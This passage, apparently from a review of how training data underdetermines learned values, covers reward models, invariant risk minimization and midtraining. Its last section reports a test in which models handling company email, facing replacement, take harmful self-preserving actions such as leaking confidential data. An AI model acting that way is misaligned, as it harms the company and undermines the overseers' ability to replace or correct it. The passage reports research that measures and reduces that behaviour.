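1. Sample new levels, or edit old ones.
2. Estimate the agent's regret on each level, which is how far its reward falls short of the best possible.
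3. Keep the levels with the highest regret and train on them.
4. Repeat as the agent improves.

An agent that pursues the wrong goal has high regret on separating levels, so the method selects those levels. In the game with cheese in a corner, every version of the method worked when 1% of levels were separating, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The best version worked in all three games at every nonzero share of separating levels, but it used the exact maximum reward for each level, which developers usually don't know. In the most complex game, one version that had to estimate this reward did worse than ordinary training.

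The method cannot select separating levels if none are sampled, though a version that could create them by editing other levels still worked. The method also needs a reliable reward on the separating levels. For value labels, people have to judge the harmless breaches and accepted harms correctly, and these are probably among the cases they disagree on most.

### How many environments are enough

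Some guarantees depend on the number of environments the data covers and not on the number of examples. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that watches an agent act in several environments and tries to infer its reward function. Write *K*(*E*) for the set of reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour in environment *E*. After *n* environments, the functions that still fit are those in every one of these sets:

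*K*(*E*₁) ∩ *K*(*E*₂) ∩ … ∩ *K*(*Eₙ*)

A new environment helps only if it removes something from this intersection. If the learner can design any environment it likes, the number it needs to find the reward of each of *d* situations to within ε is proportional to

log(*d*/ε)

where rewards run from 0 for the worst situation to 1 for the best. The learner can proceed as follows:

1. Pair up the situations and let the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other. One environment can test all the pairs at once and halve the number of candidates for the best situation. About log₂ *d* environments identify the best situation, and as many again identify the worst.
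2. For every other situation, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst situations. Adjust the odds each time to halve the range of possible rewards. This takes about log₂(1/ε) environments, because one environment can test every situation at once.

With 1,000 situations and a precision of 1%, this comes to about 10 + 10 + 7 = 27 environments. The learner still can't tell a reward function from a version with a constant added or all values multiplied by the same positive number, but these versions lead to the same behaviour in every environment.

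Real developers have to choose from a limited range of environments. Amin and Singh show that a simple strategy still works well: always pick the environment that is guaranteed to eliminate the most reward functions. To do nearly as well as the best possible strategy does with *n* environments, it needs at most

*B* = *n* × ln(*V*/ε)

environments. Here *V* is the volume of all the reward functions under consideration, and ε is how much less volume the simple strategy may eliminate. If ε is 1% of *V*, the simple strategy needs at most about 4.6 times as many environments as the best one.

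The test used an agent in a 10 × 10 maze with one square worth 10 points, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. The learner could choose where to put the walls. The error is the learner's largest mistake about any square's reward.

| Method | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Best result from a single maze | more than 5 |
| 25 random mazes | 0.97 |
| 16 chosen mazes | 0.97 |
| 25 chosen mazes | 0.27 |

The error with random mazes seemed to level off, perhaps because typical random mazes added no more information. The learner chose each maze by picking the most informative of ten samples from the same source as some of the random ones. This is good evidence that the same amount of data can resolve much more uncertainty when someone selects it for what it would rule out.

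The guarantees assume that the agent always acts in its own best interest, which people don't. If the learner also has to work out how people make mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies again, and adding environments doesn't necessarily help. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also points out that most such methods are designed to copy behaviour in the environments where it was observed, not to generalise to new tasks.

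### When the developer can't choose the environments

Value labels often come from whatever countries, websites or companies a developer has access to. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a model on data from several known environments and looks for features for which the same final classifier works best in every environment, on the theory that a cue whose reliability varies between environments is probably a shortcut.

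Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when this succeeds. Let *E* be the number of training environments and *d*ₑ the number of misleading features, meaning those whose relation to the label changes between environments. If the inputs are a linear function of the underlying features and the model is linear too, IRM finds the right predictor when

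*E* > *d*ₑ

apart from rare coincidences. If *E* is equal to *d*ₑ or smaller, the best solution by IRM's own standard generally relies on misleading features. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each environment, so more examples from the same places can't make up for having too few places.

For example, suppose a model can use two misleading cues to judge whether an act is wrong: whether it breaks a written rule and whether it makes bystanders angry. The numbers measure how strongly each cue indicates the label in three countries. The cues are equally noisy in all three.

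| Country | Written rule | Anger | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each cue varies in strength between countries A and B, but their sum is equally informative in both. Using the sum also improves accuracy in both, so with data from these two countries alone, IRM would treat it as a reliable feature and prefer a model that uses it. Adding data from country C rules out the sum and every other combination of the two cues, because none is equally informative in all three countries. But if both cues had a strength of 1.5 in the third country, their sum would still be 3 and the extra country would rule out nothing.

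Separating the candidates is harder when the inputs can depend on the features in any way and the model isn't linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that some models almost perfectly satisfy IRM's criterion but go back to using misleading features in environments far enough from those in training. With 1,000 misleading features, such a model could match the right predictor on all but about three in 100 trillion training inputs. They don't show that training would find this model, but no realistic amount of data would reveal its flaw. A guarantee against such failures would require training environments that roughly cover the range of possible ones.

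Amin and Singh's learner needs about 27 environments for 1,000 unknown rewards, whereas linear IRM needs at least 1,001 for 1,000 misleading features. The two problems differ in several ways, but the gap probably arises partly because the first learner designs each environment to answer a question, while IRM has to use the environments it is given.

### When a new source adds a shortcut

Adding a new data source can also make a model worse. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays from one hospital, then added X-rays from a second. They tested both versions on patients from both hospitals, divided into four groups by hospital and by whether they had the disease. In 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), adding the second hospital lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group, even though it made the training data more like the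 test data.

The likely cause is that diseases are more common at some hospitals than at others. In one of the datasets, 6.8% of about 243,000 X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.3% of about 113,000 in another. If these two datasets were combined, about 92% of the pneumonia cases would come from the first hospital, which would supply only 68% of the X-rays. The hospital that took an X-ray therefore becomes a useful cue for disease only when the datasets are merged. Networks can easily detect this cue, since X-rays contain traces of the hospital that took them.

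If a network uses this cue, it should do better on patients for whom the cue gives the right answer and worse on the others. Compton and colleagues found both changes in 37 of the 47 cases where performance fell.

When the total number of X-rays was held fixed, adding a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 51% of cases and raised it in the other 49%. So some of the benefit of a second hospital came from having more data, and variety alone was about as likely to hurt as to help. Adding a hospital nearly always helped with enlarged hearts, which are easier to detect, and often hurt with pneumonia. Sampling the data so that the disease was equally common at both hospitals often helped, but not always.

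Value labels could have the same problem. Suppose a developer merges confessions from an online forum, most of which labellers marked "wrong", with stories about office life, most of which they marked "not wrong". In the merged data, sounding like a confession predicts the label, even if it was useless within each collection. This could be a structural failure, because the cue improves average accuracy, and comparing seeds might not reveal it.

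### When a mixture leaves the outcome to the seed

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. In "the dog will chase the cat that can't swim", the first auxiliary verb, "will", is also the main one, so a rule that moves the first auxiliary and a rule that moves the main one produce the same question. In "the dog that can't swim will bark", the first auxiliary is "can't" and the main one is "will", so only moving the main one gives a correct question. All the questions in training and in the ordinary test were like the first example, where both rules work.

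The models also learned to copy statements. Qin and colleagues varied the statements to be copied and trained 50 models, each with a different random seed, on each version. Every model got 100% on the ordinary test. When none of the copied statements had a clause interrupting the main sentence, like "that can't swim" in the second example, none of the 50 models learned the main-verb rule. When all the copied statements had such a clause, the models strongly favoured that rule.

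Diverse data can therefore help even when it doesn't separate the candidate rules. Copying a statement doesn't show which verb to move, so both rules for questions still fit the data perfectly, but training became much more likely to arrive at the right one. In such cases, the developer depends on how a particular kind of network learns.

Mixtures of the two kinds of statement gave less predictable results. Qin and colleagues built five training sets, each with 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements to copy, and varied only the proportions of the two kinds of statement. Some runs kept switching between the rules during training, while those that stabilized ended with either 100% or 0% on the separating questions. When 10% of the statements were of the simpler kind, stable runs could reach either score, depending on the seed. Two models with opposite scores would disagree on every separating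 question even though they gave the same answers to all the ordinary ones.

The number of different sentence structures also mattered. Models trained on few structures tended to memorise individual patterns, while those trained on many learned a general rule. Intermediate variety made training unstable, and results differed between random seeds. Adding some variety could therefore increase disagreement between models. However, these models were trained from scratch with a vocabulary of 72 words, and a large pretrained model might already favour one of the rules.

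### What counts as diversity for value labels

New topics are probably the easiest kind of variety to add, but many repeat familiar patterns. A hundred new kinds of fraud would all combine harm with a broken norm. Topics where one occurs without the other are more useful. People often break dress codes and obscure regulations without harming anyone, while business competition and contact sports can cause harm that the rules allow.

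Data from different cultures is more promising, because norms often vary where harms don't. Showing someone the sole of your shoe is rude in some countries and unremarkable in others, but it injures nobody in any of them. If people in both kinds of country say it isn't wrong, their labels count against the norm rule. If each group follows local custom, the labels count against the harm rule. But the developer has to include the location in the story. Otherwise, the model is trained on the same story with opposite labels, and culture becomes hidden context of the kind Siththaranjan and colleagues describe. The developer also has to keep the country from becoming a shortcut, as the hospital did in the X-ray data.

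Adding more labellers doesn't add cases. If they judge the same thefts and assaults, the labels will be more reliable, but all three rules will still fit those labels. A more varied group of labellers can still help a developer find cases that separate the rules, but only if the developer keeps the cases with low agreement, which the ETHICS dataset excludes.

Cases where values conflict separate candidate concepts that rank those values differently. If a friend asks whether their novel is any good and it isn't, "be honest" and "spare people's feelings" lead to different replies. A thousand ordinary questions with answers that are both kind and truthful would not show which matters more. But each conflict provides evidence only about the values involved. Labels about honesty and kindness might fit the harm and norm rules equally well, and a label on one conflict between honesty and kindness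 doesn't settle how much honesty should count when the stakes are higher.

Developers can also create separating cases by changing one detail of a story. Suppose someone parks in a space reserved for a doctor. In one version the doctor arrives for an emergency and can't park, and in the other the clinic has closed for the year. The driver breaks the same norm in both, but only the first involves harm. Teney and colleagues list such edited examples among the kinds of data that can help models generalise to new cases, along with data from several environments and data that changes over time.

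A developer must think of the rival concepts before writing these pairs. Disagreements between trained models can suggest other concepts, but only if the models have learned different rules. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents learned the same wrong goal with every seed tried, so comparing them would not have led anyone to move the coin.

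## Reward models as preference data grows

Developers use a reward model's scores to select answers or to train an assistant. Both uses favour answers with unusually high scores, but labellers mostly compared ordinary answers, so the reward model is applied outside its training distribution. Two reward models that perform equally well on held-out pairs can therefore lead to different assistant behaviour.

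### Twenty-five reward models from the same labels

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same labels with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were to judge summaries of Reddit posts, to judge replies from a helpful assistant, and to judge whether a summary is consistent with its source.

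| Average held-out accuracy (standard deviation) | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit summaries | 65.8% (0.3) | 69.3% (0.7) | 71.4% (0.8) |
| Helpful replies | 66.7% (0.7) | 68.5% (0.4) | 69.2% (0.6) |
| Consistency with the source | 86.7% (0.9) | 88.3% (1.2) | 91.3% (0.5) |

The 25 models in each cell scored nearly the same on the usual test. But when each picked the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs chose differently more than half the time. This was true for both summaries and helpful replies, at every size.

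Two models picking at random would differ 94% of the time, so these models agreed more often than chance, and many of their conflicts were probably near-ties. Some conflicts were more serious, with models from other pretraining runs scoring the winning answer much lower than the model that picked it did. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because a model tends to pick answers it overrates. But models from the same pretraining run also overrated the winner, so they must have shared some of the picker's errors. The gap between models from the same run and models from other runs remained in the larger models.

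Training an assistant against one of the reward models moved its answers away from the ones labellers had seen. As this happened, the reward models' rankings of the assistant's answers diverged further, especially between models from different pretraining runs.

### What averaging fixes

One remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. Suppose one model scores an off-topic reply at 2 and four others score it at −1. The average is −0.4, so the reply loses to a decent answer that scores 0, although the first model alone would have ranked it higher.

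The labels leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, so Eisenstein and colleagues first made the models' scores comparable by adding a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each labelled pair toward a sum of zero. With the largest models, summaries chosen using a single reward model beat the assistant's ordinary summaries 85.3% of the time on average, as scored by a still larger reward model. Ensembles of five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and ensembles of five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. The larger reward model was trained on the same labels as the models it evaluated and could share their errors, but a separate language model also ranked the ensembles above single models.

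Averaging an ensemble of reward models can't remove an error that all of them make. When the researchers trained an assistant for helpfulness against an ensemble, about half its replies came out as lists. Only about 8% of replies in the preference data were lists, and the share was the same among preferred and rejected replies, so the labellers had shown no preference for them. Training separately against three of the ensemble's five members had the same effect. Rewarding summary quality doubled the length of summaries. Rewarding consistency with the source made them shorter and led the model to leave out numbers, probably because a vague summary contains fewer details that could be wrong.

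Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles flag uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that far from the training data all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Checking for disagreement between models would not have caught the lists, just as it would not have caught BERT's errors on passive sentences.

The study did not vary the amount of preference data. It used about 22,000 comparisons for helpful replies, a small number by current standards, so it does not show whether more comparisons would have made the models more similar.

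### Llama and Gemma on identical preferences

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran the closest direct test of that in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They trained reward models from different base models (the language models that training starts from) using the same preferences and training method, then varied the number of preferences.

Their interest in base models came from *Reward model interpretability via optimal and pessimal tokens* (2025), an earlier paper by Christian, Kirk and colleagues. It compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The choice of base model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how much their word rankings differed. One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. When the two scored one-word answers to a question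 about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave them to versions of "Freedom".

The 2026 study turned this observation into a measurement:

1. Ask a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
2. Score every token in the model's vocabulary as an answer, and rank them. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.
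3. Find the tokens that appear in a dictionary psychologists have validated. Some of its words express agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "ability"), and others express communion, meaning relationships ("family", "friendship").
4. Compare the median rank of each group of words between reward models.

Across the ten existing reward models and 54 versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher, with a medium effect size. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, as expected if the ranks reflect something like values. On average, the top ten answers included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities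 of the base models, before and after their developers tuned them to follow instructions.

The controlled experiment used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. Its preference data came from two non-overlapping collections, Unified Feedback and Skywork.

| Reward models compared | Preference pairs | Difference in agency and communion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama and Gemma, Unified Feedback | 13,000, 27,000 and 53,000 | Present, and tends to shrink with more data |
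| Llama and Gemma, Skywork | 77,000 | Narrows early in training, then stays |
| Llama and Gemma, Unified Feedback | 106,000 | Mitigated |
| Qwen and either of the others | Up to 106,000 | Does not close |
| Llama and Gemma, regularised training by another team | More than 630,000 | Still large |

The first three rows are encouraging because the preference data moved the two models toward each other, even though few labellers can have compared "love" with "freedom". During the Skywork run, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for words like "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and lowered them for "decision". Comparisons of ordinary answers evidently carry some information about these values.

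It took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference, and the Skywork run suggests that longer training alone isn't enough. In that run, the ranks of agency and communion words settled about a third of the way through, after roughly 50,000 pairs, and the rest of the first pass and the whole second pass did little to bring the models closer. There is only one model for each base and amount of data, so some of the differences between rows could be due to the seed.

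Qwen, from Alibaba, is the main reason not to generalise from Llama and Gemma. The Qwen-based reward model favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the others did not shrink during the Skywork run and may have grown. A gap remained at the largest amount of data, though more preference data might still have closed it.

The last row is harder to interpret because another team trained those models with a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values. So ordinary training on 630,000 pairs might not leave such a large gap. The result still shows that the number of pairs alone doesn't determine how much of the base model's influence remains after training.

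Christian and colleagues also report a similar pattern in *Inside you are many wolves* (Murthy and colleagues, 2026), which traced value trade-offs through training on human feedback. Differences between base models were largest at the start and then narrowed, but the models did not converge.

This evidence comes mostly from single-word answers. The 2025 study found similar patterns in somewhat longer ones, but a preference for the word "freedom" may be a poor predictor of how a model would score two replies to someone deciding whether to leave home. The controlled runs also used small models. In the base models, the difference between "freedom" and "love" generally grew with size, up to 70 billion parameters, so preference data may have a larger difference to remove in larger reward models.

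The measure also covers only two dimensions of value, agency and communion, and averages over many words. Two models could have the same median rank for communion words and still disagree on most comparisons between those words. A persistent gap is therefore stronger evidence that models disagree than a closed gap would be that they agree.

### Fifteen million forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected far more data, about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one and trained Qwen models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs. They measured the models' loss on 12 test sets from other sources.

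The results depended on what the test measured. On pairs where one answer contained a planted factual error, went off topic or left something out, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On questions with a checkable answer, such as maths and programming, the largest model kept improving as the data grew, while the smallest failed to generalise on any of the six tests. On subjective preferences, the loss levelled off quickly or rose at every model size.

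These votes also show how more data can remove a shortcut. People on the forum usually preferred the longer answer. Early in training, the models were right on 82% of the pairs where the longer answer had won but only 57% of those where the shorter one had. Accuracy on the first kind then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. The 15 million votes include many pairs in which the shorter answer won, and these are separating cases for "prefer the longer answer".

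### Does style explain the flat results?

Wang and colleagues suspected that the models' decreasing sensitivity to length caused the problem on subjective tests. If visitors to a website like long, heavily formatted answers, a model that has learned to ignore formatting will appear to get worse.

To check, they predicted each human choice from the difference between the model's scores together with four features of style: length, lists, headings and bold text. Every model's predictions then account for style, so a model that ignores formatting is no longer at a disadvantage.

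The correction made a large difference on two of the three subjective tests. One used choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models, and the other used labels from GPT-4. The difference grew with model size and training data, as the explanation predicts. After the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model mostly did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, so style had obscured some of the benefit of size.

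Even after correcting for style, more votes brought no improvement, which Wang and colleagues call an open question. Style seems an even less adequate explanation for the results on the third test, HelpSteer2. Trained annotators provided its labels, and correcting for style barely changed the results, but more data brought no improvement there either.

Another possible explanation is that the models had already reached the limit set by people's disagreement about these pairs. That seems unlikely for Chatbot Arena. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs matched visitors' choices about 63% of the time, while an 8-billion-parameter model that another team trained on preferences about assistants' answers reached about 71% on essentially the same test. The first model was therefore below the limit, probably because forum votes are a poor source of data on what visitors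 wanted.

### Why falling loss is not falling disagreement

Even where the loss fell steadily, the drop doesn't show that models trained on the same votes would agree more. Loss measures how well one model's predictions match the labels, and two models can each match the labels better while disagreeing more with each other.

Suppose two reward models each give the preferred answer a probability of 60% on all of 100 pairs. Each has an average loss of 0.51, and they never disagree. After more training, each gives the preferred answer 95% on 90 pairs but only 40% on the other ten, which are different for each model. Each model's loss has fallen to 0.14, but the two now disagree on 20 pairs.

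Loss can also rise when models agree with each other. If labellers split 60 to 40 on every pair, two models that both give the majority's choice a probability of 60% have a loss of 0.67. If both become overconfident and raise it to 90%, the loss is 0.98, though they still pick the same answers. Overconfidence could explain part of the rising loss on some subjective tests.

A very low loss limits how often two models can disagree. A model that picks the wrong answer gives the right one a probability of at most 50%, so its loss on that pair is at least 0.69. An average loss of 0.1 therefore means a model is wrong on at most about 14% of pairs, and two such models can disagree on at most 29%. This limit is useful when the task is detecting planted errors, where the loss can fall a long way. It is much looser for subjective choices, where even good models are wrong on about 30% of pairs and two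 of them could disagree on as many as 60%.

One comparison in *WorldPM* addresses more directly whether data narrows differences. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on three other preference datasets. Only one version had first been trained on the forum votes.

| Extra accuracy from starting with the forum votes | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
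| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 8.4 points | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Off-topic or incorrect answers | 7.7 points | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Mathematics | 5.3 points | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Chatbot Arena choices | 1.6 points | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The starting point mattered less with more preference data, and most of the change came by 100,000 pairs, which is also about where the gap between Llama and Gemma became small. However, the datasets differ in content as well as size, and in mathematics the advantage hardly shrank after 100,000 pairs. An accuracy gap also gives only the minimum disagreement between the two versions. They must have differed on at least 0.9% of the reasoning pairs in the last column, but they could have differed on several times as many.

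### Base models leave their mark on the scores

Reward models also favor text from their own base model, according to *RewardBench 2*. The researchers collected eight language models' answers to 977 prompts and had reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu (a family of assistants that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama) rank them. Each group of reward models ranked its own base model's answers higher than the other groups did, and the difference was small but statistically significant.

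Training on Tulu's own preference data, which includes answers by Tulu models, also raised the rank of Tulu's answers. But the lean toward the base model remained when the researchers compared only reward models trained on the same data. No labeller would have asked for this lean, and held-out accuracy would not reveal it if it made each model misrank about the same number of pairs.

The same project trained 120 reward models with different base models, data and settings. Among those trained on the full mixture of about 350,000 pairs, the best Llama model (8 billion parameters) had an average score of 72.8 and the best Qwen model (7 billion) had 73.3. On safety, which mostly tests whether a model prefers a proper refusal, Llama scored 89.6 and Qwen 79.8, so Qwen made about twice as many mistakes. In mathematics, Llama scored 61.7 and Qwen 71.6. A developer who looked only at the averages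 would have no reason to prefer either model.

More data did not reduce that difference. The difference on safety was 8.4 points with 80,000 pairs from Skywork, 8.3 with 270,000 from Tulu's collection, and 9.8 with both. These are the best models from a search over settings, so small changes mean little, but the models show no sign of converging.

Such differences can affect the assistant that a developer trains. The researchers used several of the reward models to train the same Tulu assistant, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks beforehand. A Tulu-based reward model with a benchmark score of 68.7 raised that average to 59.8. A Llama-based one with a slightly higher benchmark score of 69.4 raised it to only 56.4. The two had somewhat different training data, but every Llama-based reward model in the experiment improved the assistant less than the Tulu-based one did.

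### Much larger collections

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs and trained eight reward models on 26 million of them, selected in two stages. In the first stage, people checked a small set of labels, and the researchers identified the pairs that the current reward model got wrong. For each mistake, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from a larger pool, and they retrieved fewer for pairs the model got right with confidence. Language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, using the human-checked ones as examples. The researchers ran this cycle eight times.

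This strategy resembles the one that worked in the maze games, where agents trained most on the levels they handled worst. It finds cases that distinguish the right rule from whatever wrong rule the model currently follows, as long as the pool contains such cases and the human-checked set exposes the error.

The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs without human help. It used the best reward model so far, together with one trained only on human-checked labels, to decide which pairs to keep unchanged and which to re-examine. This saves a great deal of labour, but filtering for consistency could remove the rare pairs that show the current model's rule is wrong along with the labelling mistakes, because both can contradict the model.

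The suite includes both Llama and Qwen models, so it roughly tests whether the two families become more alike with far more data. The table shows the Llama-based model's lead in points, using scores from *RewardBench 2*. Negative numbers mean the Qwen-based model scored higher.

| Part of the benchmark | 350,000 pairs, 7 to 8 billion parameters | 26 million pairs, 3 to 4 billion | 26 million pairs, 8 billion |
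| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual accuracy | −0.4 | −1.2 | 4.7 |
| Precise instructions | 0.0 | −0.7 | 16.3 |
| Mathematics | −9.9 | −3.8 | 0.6 |
| Safety | 9.8 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Staying on topic | 9.3 | −0.6 | 2.0 |
| Several correct answers | −11.2 | 0.3 | 8.3 |

The gap on safety nearly disappeared, and the models became much more accurate. Given their error rates, the models trained on 350,000 pairs could have disagreed on at most 31% of the safety prompts, compared with 15% for the smaller Skywork models and 9% for the larger ones. This is probably the best evidence here that a very large and well-chosen set of preferences can overcome differences between base models. But the gap between the larger two models grew on precise instructions, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The comparison is also loose, because the base models are from different generations and Liu and colleagues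 changed how the data was selected as well as how much they used.

In their survey of 31 earlier reward models, as scores on the original RewardBench rose from about 80 to above 90, results on newer tests sometimes improved, sometimes worsened and sometimes stayed the same. Of the top 20 models on that benchmark, 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data, so agreement among them would be weak evidence that the labels determine the answer.

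### When the right answer depends on who is asking

In most tests of reward models, the same answer counts as better for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) describes a test in which the best answer changes with the request. For each of 1,097 questions, language models wrote four answers in distinct styles, such as formal and terse or casual and detailed. The models then wrote a version of the question to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, one version is a request for a precise legal definition and another is a request for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community workshop.

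The best of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested, a Skywork model trained on the 26 million pairs, ranked 70% of answer pairs correctly and picked the best of the four answers 49% of the time. A model that ranked the four answers the same way for every request would score exactly 50% on pairs and 25% on picking the best answer.

Extra preference data helped little between two generations of Skywork reward models built on the same Llama base. Skywork trained the earlier model on about 80,000 preference pairs.

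| Test | About 80,000 pairs | 26 million pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *RewardBench 2*, average score | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| *RMGAP*, accuracy on pairs | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| *RMGAP*, best of four | 42.1% | 46.6% |

The model gained 11 points on the test with a single standard of quality when trained on about 300 times as many preferences, but only 3 to 5 points where the standard depends on the request. Most preference data records which answer someone liked, and seldom compares the same two answers under different requests that change which one wins. Such comparisons would distinguish "give this person what they asked for" from "give the answer most people like". Language models labeled the benchmark, and people checked only a fifth of the questions, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

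### How quickly the returns diminish

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the amount of preference data in a more controlled way. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers, so they had a single true standard and could measure success exactly. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, adding new prompts as the data grew. The smaller models then each picked the best of up to 8,192 answers, and the large model scored the answers they picked.

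Their theory treats this as picking the largest of many random numbers with the help of noisy comparisons. With *M* comparisons, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(log *M*)

as long as the developer also lets the assistant move far enough from its original behaviour. The experiments fitted a straight line in this quantity closely, including when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

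This growth is very slow. If the fitted line continued, repeating the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a line in log *M* fitted almost equally well and would put the number at 150 million. Both figures are long extrapolations, but they exceed the largest collection described above.

Aouad and colleagues measured success by one known standard and did not compare reward models with each other. All the labels came from one source with consistent preferences, which leaves out the harder part of the problem with human values. Even in this easier setting, large increases in data brought only modest gains.

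Stating the standard explicitly may work better than adding labels. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes a rubric for each comparison and another uses it to judge the answers. The judge improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples but showed no clear gain from there to 20,000. The rubric writer scored 85.6 after 1,000 examples and 86.0 after 12,000. A rubric narrows the rules the judge could learn, which probably explains why the judge needs so few labels. But the values applied then depend on the rubric writer, and two rubric writers with the same score could still produce rubrics that reward different things.

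## Identical demonstrations that lead to different values

Reward models keep some of the values of the base models they start from, and assistants that learn from demonstrations can too. When the demonstrations fit several values, earlier training helps determine which the model learns.

Chance differences in pretraining can affect how a model generalizes after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes 278 models that differed only in their pretraining seed and finished pretraining with losses in a 5% band. After fine-tuning on the same task, their best accuracy on new cases ranged from 7% to 50%. Changing the fine-tuning seed had a much smaller effect for most of the models tested.

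Developers can also use this influence deliberately, through midtraining. They train the model on documents about the values they want it to have, after pretraining it on general text and before fine-tuning it on demonstrations. These documents look like ordinary memos, articles or stories rather than conversations with an assistant.

### Two reasons to like cream cheese

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a Llama base model on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences fit at least two values. Someone might choose cream cheese because it is cheap and easy to find, or because it is American.

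The two copies were midtrained on different documents. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to affordability, and the second's to a liking for America. After identical fine-tuning, the first copy also preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to questions about economics and culture.

More cheese preferences of the same kind would not settle which value is right, but a choice between an expensive American cheese and a cheap French one would, because the candidate values favor different cheeses.

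The documents could have produced this result in two ways. They might have determined what the model learned from the cheese conversations, or they might simply have made the model more pro-American whatever came next. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and separated the two effects. If *T* is how often a model expresses the value, they calculated

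*T*(documents and cheese) − *T*(cheese only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither)

Suppose a model gives pro-American answers 30% of the time with neither kind of training, 35% with the cheese conversations and 50% with the documents. If it reaches 55% with both, the two effects add up and the result is zero. If it reaches 70%, the result is 15 points, and the documents have changed what the model learns from the conversations.

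Of the twelve results, one for each of two values in six models, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five could have been zero. The effect on the Llama model was 16 points for America and none for affordability, while the effect on a Mistral model was 20 points for affordability and almost none for America. Some of the original code wasn't available, and each result comes from a single training run. Still, it seems that documents don't reliably determine how a model interprets its demonstrations, even when they change its values.

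### Can more demonstrations replace the documents?

Li and colleagues also tested midtraining on a more serious problem called agentic misalignment. In the test, a model handles a company's email and receives information that the company may replace it. The model can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations with users, so these situations were outside the fine-tuning distribution.

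The midtraining documents discussed principles for the model, including why a fear of being replaced can distort its judgment. The fine-tuning conversations showed an assistant acting on the same principles, and one version included the assistant's written reasoning.

| Average rate of harmful actions | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Qwen3, 32 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither kind of training | 68% | 54% |
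| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning with written reasoning | 5% | 7% |

They then kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Midtraining lowered the rate of harmful actions at every size. Without it, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many examples to reach the same rate. Qwen3 needed about 60 times as many if the examples contained only answers, and about 10 times as many if they included reasoning. Since the largest set was only 64 times as large as the smallest, the factor of 60 means that roughly 1,250 examples after midtraining lowered the rate about as much as 75,000 without it.

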